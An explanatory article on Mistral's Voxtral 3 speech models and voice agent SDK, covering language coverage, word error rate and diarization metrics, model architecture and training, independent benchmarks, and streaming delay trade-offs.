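# Voxtral 3: Mistral's speech models and voice agent SDK

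## What Mistral released, and the terms needed to follow it

Mistral AI, a Paris company known mainly for its language models, released Voxtral 3, a family of AI speech models, on 20 October 2026. Three of the models do transcription, or speech-to-text, which means converting speech into written text. A fourth does text-to-speech (TTS), generating spoken audio from text. Alongside them, Mistral released a software development kit (SDK), which is code that developers use to build on a service. The SDK connects the speech models to a language model so that developers can build voice agents, which are programs that hold spoken conversations.

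*Voxtral 3*, Mistral's announcement of the release, lists contact centres, service desks, virtual assistants and hands-free "copilots" as intended uses. It illustrates them with a staged call. A woman named Béatrice has a referral letter in French from her doctor and asks, in English, whether the agent can book the appointment. She makes a mistake while reading out the reference number and corrects herself. The agent fetches the letter, explains in English that her doctor wants her to see a dermatologist, offers a slot on Tuesday at 5:45 pm and books it once she agrees.

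The language model makes two tool calls in this exchange, which are structured requests to outside software. The first retrieves the letter and the second reserves the slot. Without tool calls, the program could chat about appointments but never make one. If the transcription model gets one digit of the reference number wrong, or keeps the digits that Béatrice took back, the agent retrieves somebody else's letter or none at all, however well it reasons and speaks afterwards.

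### The line-up

Mistral's *Voice*, the entry page to its speech documentation, describes what each of the four models is for. Its *Changelog*, a dated record of releases, lists all four as in "Public Preview", meaning customers can use them but Mistral has not yet declared them "Generally Available", its label for a finished product. The entry for the voice agent kit, released the same day, has no preview label.

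| Name | Job | Languages | Status at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 | Transcribes recordings | 50 or 53, depending on the Mistral text | Public preview |
| Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 | Transcribes recordings at higher quality | 50 or 53, as for Mini | Public preview |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe Realtime 3 | Transcribes live speech | About 45, dialects included | Public preview |
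| Voxtral TTS 3 | Generates speech | More than 35, with more than 50 dialects | Public preview |
| Voice Agents SDK | Joins live transcription, a language model and speech generation | Only those that its speech models share | Released, no preview label |

The sizes in the names can mislead: "Small" is the larger of the two models for recordings, and "Mini" the smaller and cheaper.

Mistral counts four models in the release, three for transcription and one for speech generation. Press reports differ: Cornelißen (2026), in *Voxtral 3*, also counts four, while Fernandez (2026), in *Voxtral 3*, counts five because he lists live speech generation separately, as `voxtral-mini-tts-realtime-3-0`, beside the ordinary `voxtral-mini-tts-3-0`. Four is the better count, because Mistral treats the two as one model that works "offline or in realtime".

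Mistral calls that model Voxtral TTS 3 in the changelog and on the documentation's entry page, but Voxtral Mini TTS 3 in the announcement.

### Two ways to build a voice agent

The kit produces a pipeline agent, in which separate models for listening, reasoning and speaking are joined by text. The live transcription model turns the caller's speech into text. A general language model takes that text, makes any tool calls the request requires and writes a reply. Voxtral TTS 3 then turns the reply into sound. In the basic version of Mistral's service, the language model is Mistral Small 4, according to Le Recul's *Voxtral 3* (2026), a French review of the release.

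The alternative is a single speech-to-speech model, which takes in speech and produces speech without a separate transcription step. Le Recul notes in a price comparison that ElevenLabs, a company that specialises in synthetic voices, sells both kinds.

People at Mistral have also used "speech-to-speech" for pipelines. In *Designing a speech-to-speech assistant*, a tutorial on Mistral's learning site, Costa (2026) builds an assistant from three separate models with text passing between them. The term describes what the user experiences, since speech goes in and speech comes out, but not how the assistant is built. Here, "speech-to-speech" refers only to single models.

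In a pipeline, a developer can replace one model without changing the others, for instance to put a stronger language model behind the same voice. Every exchange also produces text midway through, which software can check before anyone hears a reply. Costa places an optional filter for harmful content there. However, transcription errors carry through to the later stages, because the language model has only the transcript to work from. A plain transcript also omits anything conveyed by the caller's voice rather than the words, so "That's just great" reads the same whether the customer is happy or furious.

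Fernandez points out that the single pause a caller experiences combines delays from transcription, reasoning, tool calls, speech generation and the network. A short delay in one model is therefore weak evidence that the agent answers quickly.

### The earlier generations

Mistral built up the parts of this pipeline over fifteen months, and for most of that time it left the joining to its customers.

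Mistral released the first Voxtral models on 15 July 2025. The two main models had 24.3 billion and 4.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), according to Slator's *Mistral Debuts Open-Source Voxtral for AI Speech Translation and Transcription* (2025), a report in the language-industry press. A third version did transcription only. The two main models could also translate or summarize a recording and answer questions about it. They could turn a spoken command directly into a function call, according to The Decoder's *Mistral unveils Voxtral, an open-source speech model with lower costs*. Their output was always text, not speech, and labels for different speakers were planned but not yet available.

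The Decoder lists eight languages for this first generation: English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Hindi, German, Dutch and Italian. Mistral later said there were nine.

The second generation followed on 4 February 2026 and concentrated on transcription. Mistral's *Voxtral transcribes at the speed of sound* (2026) introduced Voxtral Mini Transcribe 2 for recordings and Voxtral Realtime for live speech. Both covered 13 languages. The model for recordings added three features that the first generation lacked. It could label who said which part, which is called diarization, and give a start and end time for every word. It also offered context biasing, which let a customer supply up to 100 words or phrases, such as product names or surnames, that the model would then recognise more often. Voxtral Realtime could produce text less than 200 milliseconds behind the speaker, fast enough for conversation.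 Mistral was already recommending it for voice agents, but told developers to connect it to their own language model and speech generator.

At that point Mistral had no speech generator. It released one, Voxtral TTS, on 23 March 2026, according to its changelog and its *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026). The trade publication Slator dates the release to 26 March in *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* (2026). The model spoke nine languages and could imitate a voice from as little as three seconds of sample audio. Mistral presented it as an output layer that customers could add to their existing transcription and language models.

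By the spring, all the parts existed, and Costa's April tutorial shows what a developer still had to do with them. The user presses the right Shift key to start recording and presses it again to stop. The developer's code saves the recording, sends it to a transcription model, passes the transcript to Mistral Small, which can search the web, and sends the answer to Voxtral TTS. The code then queues the pieces of audio it gets back and plays them in order. This works, but it relies on the second key press to signal that the user has finished speaking. A phone caller doesn't press a key, so a phone agent has to work out from the sound and the words when the caller has finished, and also cope with interruptions.

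The October release was the first in the family to include a kit from Mistral for all this. Mistral describes it as a managed pipeline that runs from capturing microphone audio to playing the reply, with connections for telephones and browsers. In a short example in Mistral's documentation, the developer names a language model and a voice, adds one sentence of instructions and opens a session. The kit handles sending the recording and moving text between models, so the example includes no code for either. Mistral also improved the parts in the same release and quickly retired some of the old ones. According to Mistral's *Voxtral TTS*, the documentation page for the March speech generator, the company deprecated that model on 31 October, about seven months after releasing it.

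Each earlier generation included at least one model with open weights, whose parameters anyone could download and run under a stated licence. Le Recul checked the licences and found that Voxtral 3 has no such model. Customers can still arrange with Mistral to run the models on their own servers or private cloud, but this self-deployment does not make the weights public.

### How many languages

Voxtral 3 supports about 50 languages, up from 13. This is one of the larger changes in the release, but Mistral has given two different counts. In its October announcement, Mistral said transcription covered 50 languages, "including 24 official EU languages". *Voxtral Transcribe 3*, a technical post of 1 December 2026, gives the total as 53, with 22 official EU languages.

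The European Union has 24 official languages, so the October figure amounts to a claim of full coverage. The December figure is two short. For the announcement, Mistral compared seven transcription systems on the 45 languages that all seven support, and listed those languages. The list includes 21 official EU languages, all except Croatian, Irish and Maltese. If 22 is right, Voxtral 3 supports only one of these three.

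The December count is probably safer because it is later and Mistral says it evaluated the models on 53 languages. A public body in Croatia, Ireland or Malta should still test the models in its own language before relying on the claim of "24 official EU languages".

These counts apply to recordings. For live transcription, Fernandez gives 45 "languages and dialects", without saying how many are separate languages. TrustList's *Voxtral 3* (2026), an entry in a software directory, says Mistral promises more than 40 languages. Speech generation covers fewer still, with more than 35 languages, including over 50 dialects, according to Mistral.

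A voice agent can converse in a language only if the live model can transcribe it and Voxtral TTS 3 can speak it. Mistral advertises conversations "across 50+ languages", but in practice this requirement limits agents to roughly 35, or fewer if live transcription doesn't cover every language that has a voice. A company could therefore use Voxtral 3 to transcribe recorded calls in a language and still be unable to build an agent that answers in it.

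### Word error rate

Support for a language also says nothing about quality. The usual measure of that is the word error rate, or WER. To calculate it, an evaluator compares a model's transcript with a correct text and counts three kinds of mistake: words that the model substituted (S), words that it deleted (D) and words that it inserted (I). The evaluator then divides the total by the number of words in the correct text (N):

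WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a caller says "Please move my appointment with Dr Martin to Tuesday afternoon" and the model transcribes it as "Please move appointment with Dr Martin to Thursday late afternoon." The model has deleted "my", substituted "Thursday" for "Tuesday" and inserted "late". That makes three mistakes in ten spoken words, a WER of 30%. A perfect transcript scores zero. WER can exceed 100% if the model inserts so many extra words that its mistakes outnumber the words spoken.

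All three mistakes count equally toward WER, although they do very different damage. Dropping "my" is harmless, but the mistaken "Thursday" sends the caller to the clinic on the wrong day. A low WER is a good sign for an agent but not a guarantee, since the few wrong words may be the names, dates and numbers its tool calls depend on.

The score also depends on the evaluator's decisions. If the correct text has "Dr" and the model writes "Doctor", most people would not call that a mistake, so evaluators first run both texts through a normaliser, a program that removes such differences of spelling and format. Mistral wrote and published one for its many languages. For Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Thai, Mistral counts wrong characters instead of wrong words. Chinese, Japanese and Thai are normally written without spaces between words, so it is often unclear where one word stops and the next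 starts.

Mistral's headline figures come from FLEURS, a public set of sentences read aloud in many languages. Mistral reported an average WER of about 4% in February for its second-generation model for recordings, and about 4% again in October for Voxtral Small Transcribe 3. The two averages aren't directly comparable because the February figure covers ten languages and the October figure covers 45, including Icelandic, Gujarati and Malayalam. The October average weights each language equally, so Icelandic counts as much as English, and a customer who needs only one language has to look up the result for that language.

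## Transcribing recordings: Voxtral Small and Mini Transcribe 3

Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 and Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 share a design and most of their features, and differ mainly in the size of their language model. Small is only slightly more accurate on the published tests, so the choice between them depends largely on how well each one handles names, which average scores don't show.

### From sound to text

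Each model has three parts, according to Mistral's technical post of December. An audio encoder converts the recording into a sequence of vectors, lists of numbers that describe the sound at successive moments. An adapter, a small neural network, shortens this sequence and converts it into a form that a language model can take as input. The language model, called the decoder, then writes the transcript one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time.

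The encoder is bidirectional, so it uses the sound both before and after each moment. This helps with unclear speech, because the end of a phrase often clarifies the beginning. It only works when the whole recording already exists, so Mistral gave its live model an encoder that uses only past sound.

Mistral built the decoders from language models it had already trained on text. Small uses Mistral Small 4, which has 119 billion parameters. Mini uses Ministral 3B and has about 4 billion parameters in total. Mistral then trained the encoder, adapter and decoder together, using mistakes in the transcript to adjust all three.

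At each step, the decoder calculates a probability for every possible next token y_i, given the audio a and the tokens it has already written:

P(y_i | y_1, …, y_(i−1), a)

The audio is enough to identify most words, but a decoder's knowledge of text matters when two words sound alike. For example, hydroxyzine, a drug for itching, and hydralazine, a drug for high blood pressure, are hard to tell apart on a poor recording. If the patient has just mentioned a rash, a decoder trained on a lot of medical text should give hydroxyzine the higher probability. A small decoder's training data may have included very few examples of either name.

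This fits Mistral's finding that starting from a larger text model improved results on medication names, places and well-known people. But a decoder that strongly favors likely words can also replace an unusual surname with a common one, or write the drug that fits the context when the speaker named the wrong one. In a medical record, the second mistake could hide the speaker's error from someone who needed to see it.

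### How long a recording can be

The adapter passes 12.5 vectors to the decoder for each second of audio, or one every 80 milliseconds. Each vector takes up one place in the decoder's context, the limited number of tokens it can handle at once. An hour of audio therefore needs:

12.5 × 60 × 60 = 45,000 places

Mini has a context of 65,536 tokens, which the audio shares with any vocabulary list, according to Mistral's documentation. An hour of audio leaves 20,536 tokens. The transcript has to fit in that remainder too, because the decoder writes it into the same sequence. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute says 9,000 words in an hour, or very roughly 12,000 tokens in English. That leaves about 8,500 tokens for vocabulary, speaker labels and timestamps. Languages whose words split into more tokens leave less.

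Audio alone would fill the context after about 87 minutes. Mistral gives Mini's limit as 60 minutes, probably because the transcript needs space too. The first Voxtral models had half the context, about 32,000 tokens, and handled recordings of up to 40 minutes.

A customer with a three-hour hearing would have to cut it into pieces. That is easy enough for plain text but awkward for speaker labels, because the model may label the same person speaker 1 in one piece and speaker 2 in the next.

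### How customers switch features on

A customer's settings reach the decoder as special markers in the same sequence as the audio. The audio comes first, followed by a context biasing marker and the customer's names or background text, if any were supplied. The next marker signals the decoder to transcribe the speech. Optional markers for language detection, timestamps and speaker labels follow, then a language tag, and finally the transcript.

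Mistral excluded the optional markers from the training loss, so the model learned to respond to them but was not trained to predict them. In use, Mistral's service inserts the markers before the decoder starts generating text, so the same model can produce either a plain or a labelled transcript.

If the customer specifies a language, such as French, the service supplies the tag for that language. Mistral calls this "language forcing". If the customer doesn't specify a language, the model can predict the tag before it writes the first word. Everything it writes afterwards depends partly on that tag, so a wrong guess can damage the whole transcript.

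To get speaker labels, the customer sets `diarize` to true. The decoder then writes the words of each stretch of speech along with a speaker number and start and end times. Many other systems first group stretches of sound by voice and then match the groups to a separate transcript. A single decoder can also use the words to tell speakers apart. For example, the words after "What's your date of birth?" probably come from someone else.

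Mistral advertised word-level timestamps for the previous model, from February, but its documentation for Mini Transcribe 3 mentions segment-level ones. Customers who need word-level timestamps, for example to cut audio at exact words, should check before switching.

### Four phases of training

Pre-training was the longest phase. Mistral exposed the models to a large variety of audio, from which they learned to connect speech with text.

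In the second phase, Mistral doubled the context length using YaRN, a method that rescales how a model represents each token's position so that it can handle longer sequences than it was first trained on. If Mini's 65,536-token context came from this doubling, its context was 32,768 tokens before.

The third phase was a short "cooldown" on high-quality examples with careful transcripts. Mistral lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model. Large changes are useful early in training, but towards the end they can undo what the model has learned.

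Mistral ended with direct preference optimisation (DPO) to fix "targeted issues". DPO uses pairs of outputs for the same input, one better and one worse. In its standard form, training minimises this loss for each pair:

−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|a) / π₀(y⁺|a)) − log(π(y⁻|a) / π₀(y⁻|a)) ] )

Here y⁺ is the better transcript of audio a and y⁻ the worse one. π is the model's current probability for a transcript, and π₀ is its probability before this phase. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preferences count. The loss falls as y⁺ becomes more probable relative to y⁻ than it was before this phase. Mistral used "offline" DPO, which works with pairs collected in advance.

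Speech models sometimes repeat a phrase over and over or write words during silence. Ordinary training on correct transcripts cannot directly penalise specific errors like these. With DPO, a developer can use the faulty output as the worse member of a pair.

### Read speech in 45 languages

For its main accuracy test, Mistral ran seven systems on FLEURS, which has about three hours of speech per language. It tested each system twice, once with the language specified and once with the system detecting it. The lower score in each row below is presumably from the test with the language specified, since that should help.

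| System | Lower average WER | Higher average WER |
|---|---|---|
| Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft AI Transcribe 2 | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe (Google) | 4.5% | 6.1% |
| Scribe v2 (ElevenLabs) | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT Transcribe (OpenAI) | 5.6% | 6.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 (OpenAI) | 14.9% | 16.0% |

Small and Microsoft's model tie for first place, each getting about one word in 25 wrong. Mistral called Small's result "state-of-the-art" in its October announcement. Its list of systems that Small "outperforms" included Whisper, Scribe v2 and Gemini but not Microsoft's model. In its December post, Mistral was more exact and said that Small matches Microsoft's model. Le Recul had complained in October that Mistral's own charts, read in full, did not support several of the claimed first places, and the complaint is fair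 in this case.

Mistral ranks Mini third. On the lower scores, Mini ties with Gemini for third to one decimal place, but Gemini does much worse on the higher ones. Both Voxtral models' scores differ by only 0.1 points between the two settings. This consistency is useful when, for example, an office in Brussels doesn't know whether its next recording will be in French or Dutch.

Mini's result is impressive for a small model. Mistral puts it in the same size class as Whisper, which is generous, since Whisper large-v3 has about 1.5 billion parameters and Mini has 4 billion. Whisper's average also needs care, because a few languages that a system handles very badly can dominate an average over 45. For example, a system with a WER of 4% in 40 languages and 100% in the other five would average 14.7%, close to Whisper's lower score, but would still be usable in most of them.

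The gap between Small and Mini is half a percentage point, or five words in a thousand. Few readers would notice the difference unless those words were names.

### Who said what

A transcript of a meeting is of limited use if nobody can tell who agreed to what. To score diarization, Mistral uses the concatenated minimum-permutation word error rate, or cpWER. The evaluator joins up everything each person really said, joins up everything the model put under each label, and calculates one error rate over all the speakers. The model's labels are only numbers, so the evaluator tries every way of matching labels to people and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes:

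cpWER = lowest total of (S + D + I) over all matchings / total words spoken

Suppose a clerk and a caller have this 20-word conversation. The clerk asks, "Can you come on Tuesday morning?" The caller answers, "No, I work until noon." The clerk says, "Then come at two," and the caller replies, "Two is perfect, thank you."

If a model transcribes every word correctly but puts the caller's "No" at the end of the clerk's question, its ordinary WER is 0%. Its cpWER is 2/20, or 10%, because the clerk's text has one inserted word and the caller's text has one deleted word. If the model also writes "nine" instead of "noon", cpWER rises to 15%. If instead its only mistake is to give the clerk's whole line "Then come at two" to the caller, cpWER is 40%, because four words are missing from the clerk's text and four are added to the caller's. Each word under the wrong speaker counts twice, which is one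 reason cpWER scores look so high next to ordinary WER.

In Mistral's test, Small had a cpWER of 18.4% and Mini 18.6%. Pyannote, a specialist in diarization, came next with 19.0%, followed by Microsoft AI Transcribe 2 (20.3%), Scribe v2 (23.0%), Mistral's own Voxtral Mini Transcribe 2 (30.9%) and Gemini 3.5 Transcribe (38.4%).

Mini's score fell from 30.9% with Mistral's previous model to 18.6%, a cut of about 40% in eight months. This improvement is much more secure than the lead over Pyannote, which is 0.6 points for Small and 0.4 for Mini on a fairly narrow set of recordings.

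Mistral averaged the scores over five public test sets. Two come from AMI, a collection of English-language meetings, one recorded with headset microphones and the other with a single distant microphone. Switchboard and CallHome contain telephone conversations, and AISHELL-4 contains meetings in Mandarin. Mistral used 30-minute versions of the AMI and AISHELL recordings so that more of the competing services could process them. The results provide considerable evidence about diarization in English and some about Mandarin, but very little about the other 50 or so languages.

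The reference transcripts used for scoring may also contain errors. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models independently, dropped AMI's distant-microphone set from its tests in February because of the quality of the set's transcripts, according to its *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology*. When a reference transcript is wrong, a model loses points for being right. All seven systems were scored against the same flawed transcripts, so the large gaps between them probably hold, but a gap of half a point may not.

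Mistral argues that diarization should be judged by whether words are assigned to the right speaker, rather than by time. The traditional measure, the diarization error rate, adds up the time during which a system misses speech, detects speech that isn't there or picks the wrong speaker, and divides it by the total time spoken. If the system's label for a two-second turn starts half a second late, a quarter of the turn counts as missed, even if every word appears under the right name. Evaluators often ignore small offsets at the edges of a turn, but this only reduces the problem.

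Artificial Analysis independently reached a similar view. It says the traditional measure mostly scores how transcription services time their words, so it instead uses a word diarization error rate, which is the share of words that a system assigns to the wrong speaker or during which it detects no speaker. A system that assigns 12 of 200 words to the wrong speaker and detects no speaker during another four scores 8%. Unlike cpWER, which Mistral uses, this measure doesn't penalise a misheard word under the right speaker, so it scores speaker identification separately from word recognition.

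Both measures suit someone who wants readable minutes. An editor who needs to cut one speaker out of a recording also needs accurate timing, which a good cpWER doesn't guarantee.

### Names, drugs and product terms

Context biasing addresses the words on which a general model is weakest. Mistral's documentation recommends it for names, drugs and product terms that come out misspelled. With it switched on, the probability of each token depends on the customer's terms c as well as on the audio:

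P(y_i | y_1, …, y_(i−1), a, c)

If a clinic's list contains "Dr Szczepański", the correct spelling is available to the decoder when it reaches a sound that could be written in several ways. The list doesn't change the model, so the customer can use a different list for every recording without any retraining.

The previous version took only words and phrases, and Mistral had optimised it for English. Voxtral 3 also accepts free text. A clinic could add a sentence saying that the recording is a dermatology consultation, which might help the model recognise drug names that weren't listed. All this takes up a modest amount of context, with a thousand tokens of background using as much as 80 seconds of audio.

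Mistral says that biasing improves recall, the share of the relevant terms that the transcript gets right. WER is a poor measure of this improvement. Suppose a set of recordings contains 4,000 words, including 40 mentions of drugs, and the model gets 28 of the 40 right without a list and 36 with one. Recall rises from 70% to 90%, but WER improves by only 0.2 percentage points. A fair test also has to count false alarms, where the model writes a listed term that nobody said. A long list of surnames makes these more likely, since some will sound like ordinary words or like each other.

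Soniox, a company that sells transcription, says in *Custom vocabulary and context biasing* that context biasing barely helps with phone numbers and account IDs. The difficulty is formatting digits and symbols correctly, which a vocabulary list does little to improve. This is general advice, not a test of Voxtral, but the reasoning also applies to Voxtral. A clinic that lists its doctors in advance still can't usefully list every reference number a patient might read out.

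### An independent ranking

Artificial Analysis provides the best outside check on accuracy. It sends about eight hours of English audio to each company's public service and combines results from three sets of recordings. Half of the score comes from AA-AgentTalk, 469 short clips of the kind of speech voice agents receive. Speeches in the European Parliament and companies' earnings calls each contribute a quarter.

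AA-AgentTalk has two advantages over FLEURS. Artificial Analysis keeps it private, so developers can't train on it, even by accident. Its clips also sound like real requests. In one sample, a caller asks for a payment plan, gets a letter of the account number wrong and corrects it, much as Béatrice does in Mistral's staged call.

Results for ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 in Artificial Analysis (2026), a February post introducing the current test, show how the weighting works. Scribe v2 had a WER of 1.6% on the agent clips, 4.1% on the earnings calls and 1.8% on the parliamentary speeches:

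0.5 × 1.6 + 0.25 × 4.1 + 0.25 × 1.8 ≈ 2.3%

The same model made more than twice as many mistakes per word on earnings calls as on either of the other two sets. Earnings calls have technical language and people talking over each other.

On 24 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* showed Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 tied for fifth place with a model from Zoom, both with a WER of 2.1%. Models from Alibaba (1.7%), ElevenLabs (1.9%), Microsoft and China Telecom (both 2.0%) ranked higher. Mini had a WER of 2.2%, Gemini 3.5 Transcribe 2.6% and OpenAI's GPT Transcribe 3.3%.

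These results are very good and support Mistral's claim of improvement. Voxtral Mini Transcribe 2 scored 3.6% on the same leaderboard, so its successor makes about 40% fewer mistakes. This helps existing customers, because Mistral deprecated the older model on 31 October and names Mini Transcribe 3 as the replacement, according to Mistral's *Voxtral Mini Transcribe 2* (2026).

The leaderboard is harder to reconcile with the October claim of state-of-the-art results "including in English". By late November, four systems had better English scores, though only by 0.1 to 0.4 points. One was ElevenLabs' Scribe v3, the successor to the Scribe v2 model that Mistral used for comparison in October and again in December.

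Small differences on the leaderboard deserve little weight. In September, StepAudio 3 ASR, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, took first place with 1.7%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026). Two months later the leaderboard showed it at 2.5%, although Artificial Analysis lists no new version of the test in between. That 0.8-point change is larger than the gap between first place and tenth.

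Rankings also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in April that Mistral's original Voxtral Small, from 2025, was among the three most accurate systems, with a score of 2.9%. By November its score had improved slightly to 2.8%, but it had fallen to joint 15th place.

A model's accuracy can depend as much on the company that hosts it as on the model itself. The November leaderboard lists Whisper large-v3 from three hosts, with WERs of 4.1%, 4.5% and 10.1%. A customer that runs Voxtral on its own servers may therefore get a different score from Mistral's service, and should repeat a few tests there.

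The Voxtral models are weaker on speed. Small takes 74 seconds to transcribe an hour of audio. Mini takes 43, compared with 34 for its predecessor and about 11 for Microsoft's model. Large language-model decoders tend to be accurate but slow, because they write one token at a time. Nvidia's Parakeet, which uses a lighter kind of decoder, transcribes an hour in under six seconds on one host but makes about twice as many mistakes as the Voxtral models. A minute's wait hardly matters for one meeting, but a company with a million archived calls would have to wait longer or run more of the job in parallel.

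### What this means for telephone calls

Transcripts of call centre recordings are likely to contain more errors than the 4% measured on FLEURS, which is one wrong word in 25. The people in FLEURS read prepared sentences one at a time. They rarely hesitate or change their minds halfway through, and nobody interrupts them. Callers hesitate, change their minds and get interrupted, often in noisy places such as a car or a kitchen.

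Traditional telephone connections carry only frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz. Much of the difference between "s" and "f" lies above that range, which is why people say "S for sugar" on the phone. A model can use its knowledge of text to make up for the loss in ordinary sentences, but not in a surname or a booking code, where nearly any letter is possible.

Mistral's cpWER test is more relevant here than FLEURS because it includes real telephone conversations. But Small's published average of 18.4% also covers meetings and counts speaker mistakes as well as wrong words, so you can't work out from it how many words Small gets wrong on the phone. The agent clips from Artificial Analysis come closest to the content of such calls, but they are only in English. None of these tests matches a French insurer's noisy recordings. Mistral has tested both French and telephone speech, but the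 headline results don't cover the two together.

Short answers make diarization harder. AssemblyAI, a competitor, advises its own customers that each speaker should talk for at least 30 seconds without interruption. It warns that its model may perform poorly on people who say only phrases like "Yeah" or "Sounds good", and that background noise and overlapping speech reduce accuracy. Voxtral works differently and may handle short answers better, but a caller who mostly says "yes" gives any system little speech to distinguish them by.

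Call centres can often avoid this problem, because many telephone systems can save the agent and the caller on separate channels, and each channel then needs only an ordinary transcript. Those transcripts can still contain wrong words. A company can learn more about these errors from fifty of its own calls than from any of the averages above, provided that it counts wrong names and numbers separately. That count would also show whether Small is worth choosing over Mini, since Mistral reports that a larger text model helps with names.

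## Live transcription and knowing when a speaker has finished

A voice agent needs a transcript while the caller is still talking and a signal when the caller has finished. In Voxtral 3, Voxtral Mini Transcribe Realtime 3 provides both. Developers can choose how much accuracy it gives up for speed.

### Working without the rest of the sentence

When a customer rings a shop and says, "I'm calling about the flower arrangement," the word "flower" sounds the same as "flour", and only the next word shows which one is meant. A model transcribing a recording already has that next word, but a live model must either guess or wait for it. The wait is called the streaming delay, which is how far the transcript lags behind the speech. At an ordinary speaking rate, half a second of delay gives the model about one more word to work with.

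The easy way to build a live transcriber, cutting the incoming sound into short chunks and running a recording model on each, works badly at short delays. *Voxtral Realtime* (Liu, Ehrenberg, Lo and colleagues, 2026), Mistral's paper on the live model it released in February, explains that the recording model learned to transcribe with later sound available, and that lacking it hurts more as the delay gets shorter. Mistral instead trained a model for live use from the start. According to the company's December post, the Voxtral 3 live model has a similar architecture, so the paper is the best guide to how it works, although sizes and other details may have changed.

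The February model's audio encoder is causal, meaning it processes each moment of audio without using any sound that comes after it. It produces one vector every 20 milliseconds and looks back over the last 15 seconds. The adapter merges these vectors in groups of four, so the decoder receives one every 80 milliseconds, as in the models for recordings. The decoder looks back over 8,192 of these steps, about 11 minutes.

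Both windows slide forward with the call, so the model's memory use stops growing and it can transcribe a stream of any length, without the one-hour limit of Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3. But by the twentieth minute of a call, the decoder can no longer directly access a surname spelled out in the first minute.

### One token every 80 milliseconds

The February model produces exactly one token per step. To do so, the decoder adds the vector for the newest sound to the vector for the token it produced last, and calculates a probability for each possible next token:

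P(z_t | z_1, …, z_(t−1), a_1, …, a_t, τ)

Here z_t is the token at step t, a_1 to a_t are the audio up to that step, and τ is the streaming delay. The formula for recordings used the whole audio instead of a_1 to a_t.

At many steps the decoder has no text to write, because nobody is speaking or a word is still incomplete, so it outputs a padding token. Once a word has ended and the delay has passed, it outputs a word-boundary token and then the pieces of the word, one per step.

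Suppose a caller finishes the word "dermatologist" two seconds into the call, the word splits into three pieces, and the delay is 480 milliseconds, or six steps. The boundary token comes at about 2.48 seconds and the pieces at 2.56, 2.64 and 2.72, so the complete word is 720 milliseconds behind the caller. This is why Liu and colleagues define the delay as a minimum. Computation and the network add further time.

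The developer's own code can add delay too. Mistral's sample program for live transcription sends audio in 100-millisecond packets, so the first sound in each packet waits 100 milliseconds before it is sent. That hardly matters when the model's delay is set to 480 milliseconds, but at the shortest setting, 80 milliseconds, it can more than double the lag.

One token per step is enough for normal speech. English speech at 150 words a minute produces roughly 3.3 text tokens and at most 2.5 boundary tokens a second, and the model has 12.5 steps a second. Very fast speech leaves fewer spare steps, as do languages whose words split into many tokens. The researchers also leave out the boundary token between words due at the same step, which they found lowered the error rate on three test languages. Words without boundary tokens between them look like the ordinary text the decoder was first trained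 on, so it can use more of that training.

The server also has to complete the steps on time. If it manages only ten a second, the transcript is 12 seconds behind after one minute of speech, and the gap keeps growing. vLLM's *Voxtral Mini 4B Realtime 2602*, a guide to running the February model with a popular open-source server program, gives the model's speed on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory as more than 12.5 tokens a second, the rate one conversation requires.

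Mistral taught the model this timing with transcripts that gave the time of every word. The researchers used those times to work out which token, including padding, was correct at each step. The model learned what to write and when to write it in the same training, without a separate program to detect speech.

During training, the vectors for text kept growing while those for sound shrank. Since the decoder adds the two together, the text increasingly outweighed the sound, and the model began to ignore the audio and continue its own transcript. If this went far enough, the model would produce fluent sentences that nobody said. Liu and colleagues stopped this with a penalty that kept the decoder's raw scores for possible tokens from growing without limit.

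### How the network receives the delay setting

Developers want different delays for different applications. Live captions for a lecture can lag by two seconds, but a phone agent has to respond faster. Mistral trained its February model to work at thirty delays, from 80 to 2,400 milliseconds in steps of 80, by picking a delay at random during training. This avoided the need to train a separate model for each delay.

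The chosen delay has to reach the network somehow, because it changes the right answer. If a word ended 80 milliseconds ago, its boundary token is due at the shortest setting, while at 960 milliseconds the right output is padding. A small neural network converts the delay τ into a list of numbers, g(τ), and the decoder uses that list in every one of its layers:

y = h + FFN( RMSNorm(h) ⊙ (1 + g(τ)) )

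In this formula, h is the layer's internal state after it has drawn on earlier steps, and y is the state it passes on. RMSNorm rescales h to a standard size, ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number, and FFN is the feed-forward network that makes up the rest of the layer. If g(τ) is 0.2 at some position, the number there becomes 20% larger before it enters the feed-forward network. If g(τ) is zero everywhere, the layer behaves as it would in an ordinary language model.

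This adds only five million parameters to a 4.4-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues also tried adding the delay to the decoder's input. In another test, they wrote it into the text as a special token, which the system would have to repeat as the window slides. Both alternatives gave higher error rates on the three languages they tested.

Mistral kept the method for Voxtral 3. According to its documentation, the delay can be 80 to 1,200 milliseconds, or 2,400, which makes 16 possible settings if the steps are still 80 milliseconds long. The developer sets one delay for the whole session, even though the caller may say "yes" in one turn and spell out a Polish surname in the next.

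### What extra delay buys

The February paper details the trade-off. The FLEURS scores here cover 13 languages, the Switchboard scores cover telephone conversations, and the CHiME-4 scores cover English speech with background noise. The figures are Mistral's own word error rates, except for Chinese and Japanese, where they are character error rates.

| Delay | FLEURS | Switchboard | CHiME-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
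| 240 ms | 10.8% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| 480 ms | 8.7% | 11.9% | 15.0% |
| 960 ms | 7.7% | 11.4% | 13.2% |
| 2,400 ms | 6.7% | 11.6% | 12.2% |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe 2, on whole recordings | 5.9% | 11.5% | 10.4% |

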